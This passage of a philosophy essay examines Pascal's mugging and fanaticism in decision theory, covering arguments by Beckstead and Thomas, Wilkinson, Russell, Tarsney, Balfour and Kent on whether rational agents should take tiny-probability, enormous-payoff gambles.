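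Being averse to risk doesn't help by itself. Beckstead and Thomas consider Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, in which an agent adjusts the probabilities before combining them with utilities. Suppose Pascal squares his chance of winning. A chance of 10⁻¹⁶ then counts as 10⁻³², so the promise of 10¹⁸ days is worth 10⁻¹⁴ utils and he keeps his wallet. But the mugger can promise 10³⁴ days, and paying is worth

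10⁻³² × 10³⁴ − 1 = 99 utils.

Larry Temkin has written at length about giving up transitivity, an option that Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave aside. Giving it up would create a problem for Pascal if the mugger let him choose from the whole series at once. Each gamble would be better than the option before it, and the original certainty would be better than the last gamble, so whichever he picked, another option would be better.

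Beckstead and Thomas make timidity harder to accept by dividing a trade into smaller steps. It may otherwise seem the easiest of the three to accept, since it only requires Pascal to turn down one trade. Suppose a raffle has a 0.1 chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer proposes a machine that saves 10,000, but has a 1 per cent failure rate and saves only 999 when it fails. Her next design saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand redesigns, the machine has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody when it fails. Anyone who thinks the original is at least as good as this must reject at least one of the redesigns, and so turn down a tenfold increase in the number saved because of a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one person fewer.

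### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism, at least about moral value. In his main example, Dyson's Wager, a donor has $2,000. Giving it to a charity that distributes bed nets would certainly prevent one death from malaria. Giving it to speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, would have a tiny chance of making an enormous number of blissful lives possible. If the chance is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the number of lives is 10¹⁰², the research is worth 100 expected lives. Wilkinson grants that funding the research seems wrong, but argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications.

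A donor who refuses has to turn down attractive trades like those in the continuum argument. She also has to either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. For example, if Pascal's utility is bounded at 10¹² utils, he prefers a 99 per cent chance of 1,000 happy days to one happy day for certain. If both prizes are 10¹⁴ times larger, he prefers the smaller, certain prize. A probability threshold avoids that reversal, but then a chance just above the threshold counts in full and a chance just below it counts for nothing.

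Wilkinson's other arguments concern value that the agent can't affect. Kosonen sets out a related argument, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose Pascal can either save one life for certain or take a 28 per cent chance of saving four. People on a distant planet face a risk of their own, and his gamble succeeds exactly when none of them survives.

| Lives saved | 28% chance | 24% chance | 24% chance | 24% chance |
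|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| In total, if Pascal chooses the sure thing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| In total, if Pascal gambles | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both choices have the same chance of a total of two and the same chance of a total of three. But gambling has a 28 per cent chance of four and a 24 per cent chance of one, while the sure thing has a 24 per cent chance of four and a 28 per cent chance of one. The gamble's total therefore stochastically dominates the sure thing's, so gambling is better when the total includes the planet. If events on the planet shouldn't affect how Pascal ranks his options, gambling is also better when the total excludes it.

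The same reasoning applies to much smaller chances if the planet has more possible totals. If there are 10¹⁶ equally likely totals above zero, and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that nobody there survives, this reasoning implies that a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of saving 10¹⁶ + 1 lives is better than saving one life for certain.

Wilkinson finds another argument more compelling, based on our ignorance of how much value existed in the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose an agent denies that some long shot is better than a sure good. If she is uncertain enough about that value, the long shot may give a stochastically dominant total, and she should then choose it, just as background uncertainty could oblige Pascal to pay on Tarsney's earlier theory. But if archaeologists discovered the exact amount, she would again deny that the long shot was better, whatever the amount was. So she already knows how she would rank the two options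 if she learned more, yet she ranks them differently today.

### Objections to fanaticism

In a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell", Kosonen shows how badly a fanatic can fare. Every fifty years Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, humanity wins a blissful future, but if it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next toss. In the first offer that Satan spells out in full, the coin has a one in a googolplex chance of ever landing heads, but he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets if it does. Pascal accepts, and is pleased with his decision even after the coin lands tails.

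A fanatic could reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about a googolplex planets, but most of the horror of the example comes from a billion years of almost certain torture, which is easier to judge. The case also undermines a common argument for maximising expected utility, that it is very likely to work out best in the long run, because a policy of refusing is overwhelmingly likely to work out better here.

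Russell (2021) argues in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind the arguments about remote events count against fanaticism. The distant-planet argument relies on separability, the principle that what happens somewhere an agent can't affect makes no difference to which of her options is better. Unrestricted separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

To show this, he adapts Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's argument about tickets linked by a penny toss. A St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives is better than one that creates one life fewer in each outcome, at the same odds. By separability, playing the better game both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing the poorer game in both places. But if a penny toss links the two poorer games as it linked the tickets, together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies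 of the better game, so they can't be worse.

A defender of fanaticism can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle avoids the contradiction and is enough for the distant-planet argument. But Russell asks what would justify the restriction, since the reason for ignoring distant events seems to apply to every gamble.

The Indus Valley argument has a more serious problem. It relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection, by which one option isn't better than another before a question is answered if it wouldn't be better given any possible answer. But fanatics have to break this principle. They must think that some gamble like the St Petersburg game is better than every prize it could pay, as Lin did when she kept her undecided ticket. Suppose a second, independent ticket offers slightly larger prizes at the same odds, so that it is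 better than the first by stochastic dominance. Whatever the second ticket pays, it will then be no better than the first ticket while the first is still undecided. So the fanatic also ranks the tickets differently now from the way she knows she would if she learned more.

Wilkinson therefore can't use Negative Reflection against his opponents while remaining a fanatic. Russell shows that restricted principles can still support arguments for fanaticism. But he says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds every consistent position strange.

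### Tarsney against a general refusal

If the arguments for fanaticism are inconclusive, Pascal might try to defend the opposite rule, that rational agents must refuse long shots. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that such a rule should also cover small increases in a chance the agent already has. For example, someone deciding whether to vote usually thinks her candidate already has a reasonable chance of winning, and her vote raises that chance slightly. Under the extended rule, a large enough sure improvement would always be better than a sufficiently small shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better that outcome is.

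Tarsney proves that this rule conflicts with three principles. Acyclicity forbids circular preferences. Minimal dominance requires an agent choosing between two certain outcomes to prefer the better one. The third principle is that any outcome could be better or worse.

The proof is easiest to follow with an absurdly high threshold, so suppose Pascal always prefers one extra happy day for certain to any shift of one third in probability. The table shows how many happy days he would receive in each of three equally likely cases.

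| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Pascal starts with a two-thirds chance of four days and otherwise nothing. Option B adds one day in every case, while A raises the chance of four days from two-thirds to certainty, so Pascal's rule makes him prefer B. It likewise makes him prefer C to B and D to C. But he also prefers A to D, because A gives him four days for certain and D gives him three, so his preferences form a cycle. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁶ produces the same kind of cycle with 10¹⁶ cases. Tarsney concedes that such a long cycle would be hard to exploit, but still counts it as a serious drawback.

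So no theory that satisfies the three principles can always favour the sure improvement. An agent who maximises bounded utility also has a complete and transitive ranking of her options, and Tarsney shows that she must therefore prefer the tiny shift in some cases. Suppose Pascal is 99.9999 per cent certain to receive 10¹⁴ happy days and will otherwise have nothing, and the mugger offers to raise his chance by 10⁻¹⁶. With a bound of 10¹² utils, the increase is worth 10⁻⁴ utils. The wallet makes a noticeable difference only in the one-in-a-million case where Pascal has nothing else, so its expected value is about 10⁻⁶ utils. Pascal hands over the wallet because the increase is worth more.

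Tarsney recommends a position between fanaticism and its opposite, on which an agent may have no preference between a sure good and a long shot. She can choose freely at first, but must then treat her choices as preferences and stay consistent with them. In the table, she could trade A for B and B for C, but would then refuse D, because she has treated C as at least as good as A, and A is better than D. This lets Pascal refuse long shots for a very long time without ending up with a sure loss. It gives him no reason to refuse the mugger tonight, and Tarsney doesn't try to answer the existing arguments for fanaticism.

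An argument of Russell's about incomparable options suggests that someone in this middle position may have to reject Negative Reflection too. Suppose Pascal thinks neither his wallet nor the long shot is better, and that adding a lollipop to the long shot wouldn't change this. One plan gives him the long shot and a lollipop if a coin lands heads, and his wallet if it lands tails. The other gives him his wallet on heads and the long shot on tails. The first plan is better overall, since it offers the same things at the same odds, plus a lollipop. But whichever way the coin lands, he won't then think that the first plan gave him anything better.

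### Must a fanatic pay the mugger?

Fanaticism means that for any fixed probability, some prize is large enough to make the gamble worth taking. This alone doesn't establish that Pascal should pay the mugger, because his credence in the promise can fall as the promise grows. If it falls quickly enough, no promise is large enough to make up for its improbability, and a fanatic can keep his wallet.

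Fanaticism about morality also doesn't settle what Pascal should do for his own sake. The distant-planet argument concerns lives in different places, while Bostrom's mugger offers happy days to one man. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of happy life have bounded value, but they find a bound even less plausible for other goods, such as the number of lives saved. Someone could therefore refuse Bostrom's offer on prudential grounds and still have no reason to dismiss Yudkowsky's threat to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

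If Pascal does care about everyone's happiness, a fanatic might tell him to look for a better long shot. Suppose that giving his wallet to astronomers who search for dangerous asteroids would have a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of saving 10¹⁸ happy days. The donation would be worth 10,000 utils, while the mugger's offer is worth 100. The mugger can raise his offer to a million utils by promising 10²² days instead. But if humanity survives, its future could contain far more than 10²² happy days. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10⁵² lives in digital form, so the donation may also have some chance of a payoff that large.

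Known physics gives no way to create 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. If it is possible, a civilisation that survives another million years might be more likely to discover how than a stranger in an alley is to know already. When two uses of the money could lead to the same prize, the fanatic only has to compare their probabilities, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger prize. The many competing muggers in the last section gave Pascal a similar reason to wait.

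This reply has two weaknesses. First, Pascal needs to believe that the better cause has the higher chance of *every* prize the mugger might name, and he has little evidence about prizes that known physics rules out. Second, even if he is right, he still accepts most of the mugger's argument, so he should give his wallet to the astronomers, and then everything else he could spare without reducing his ability to give more.

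### A mugger without magic

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger claims no special powers. In a pub, he asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He adds that the brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so buying this pint will save everyone.

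This Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion, and the chance that the pint would stop it, if the plague is real, at one in a million. Together these make 10⁻¹⁵. The mugger shows him published estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years, which is long enough for about 10¹⁶ more people to live. The pint therefore saves

10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 expected lives.

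Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out early anyway. If we ignore everyone who would live before that later catastrophe, this reduces the figure to 0.1 lives. At 20,000 days per life, that is still worth 2,000 days (the dialogue says 200, which doesn't match its own figures), so Pascal buys the pint.

Several earlier replies don't help here. Plagues and vaccines fit an ordinary picture of the world, so Pascal can't ignore them under Kaczmarek's principle. His credence is also too high to ignore on Monton's view, since it is twice the threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. But unlike Bostrom's mugger, this one can't raise the stake whenever Pascal expresses more doubt, because he has no larger future to offer. One in a million is a generous estimate for the story about the electricity bill. If Pascal lowers it to one in 10¹², the pint is worth 0.002 happy days, or about three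 minutes.

Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that he will face the same kind of mugging for the rest of his life, because any choice might affect the future of humanity. Driving to one shop might take him near a diplomatic building, where he could crash into an envoy who is on the way to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched danger for the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make some future leader slightly more irritable. The mugger agrees that such stories can be told about every act, but denies that their probabilities are exactly equal, and says that even the smallest difference is enough to settle the choice.

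Hiller and Hasan's argument had the same difficulty with exact cancellation, but here the stake is fixed. If the expected future contains 10¹⁴ lives, or 2 × 10¹⁸ happy days, a difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ in the chance of extinction is worth one happy day. Smaller differences matter less, so the two risks only have to be nearly equal. It is hard to know whether they are that close. Pascal also has no idea which shop is safer, and trying to find out takes time he could use for something else. The warning is more worrying when he knows which choice is safer, as with a donation that slightly reduces the risk of a real pandemic. He can't dismiss that case on the grounds that the person asking for the money is probably a liar.

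### Long shots in practice

Scientists who want money for research with uncertain but enormous effects face a version of this problem. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) argues for a search for physics beyond quantum theory. A discovery might make computing, and therefore AI, far more powerful, and Kent would rather humans made it while they can still steer how AI develops. He has long argued that people should judge risks by their impact as well as their probability. In 2000 he criticised assessments of the danger that a collider experiment might destroy the Earth. Even an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on that probability allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive, and very roughly 10¹³ if future people count.

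Kent recognises that the same reasoning invites Pascal's mugging, with many improbable hypotheses competing for attention. Before acting on one, he wants at least a reliable lower bound on its probability, a reliable upper bound on its impact, and a search for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is as high or higher. Bostrom's mugger fails the second check because he can always promise more. Balfour's mugger passes it because the Earth can support only so many people, but he fails the first because he offers no evidence that sets a lower bound on his story's probability. A search for alternatives would also turn up ordinary vaccine research.

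Kent applies the checks to his own proposal less completely. He gives a credence of 0.1 to measurements that quantum theory doesn't allow, and 0.01 to their producing much more powerful computing in the medium term. Those probabilities are much higher than Pascalian ones, but his case also depends on whether humans would use the discovery better than AI would, and he doesn't quantify that or the size of the impact. He thinks that credences a thousand times smaller than his would still justify the research, unless the mugging problem requires scaling down the impact very substantially. He doesn't say how to tell whether it does. His checks also set no minimum probability, so a well-supported chance of 10⁻¹⁶ could pass them if the stake were large enough and no better option were found.
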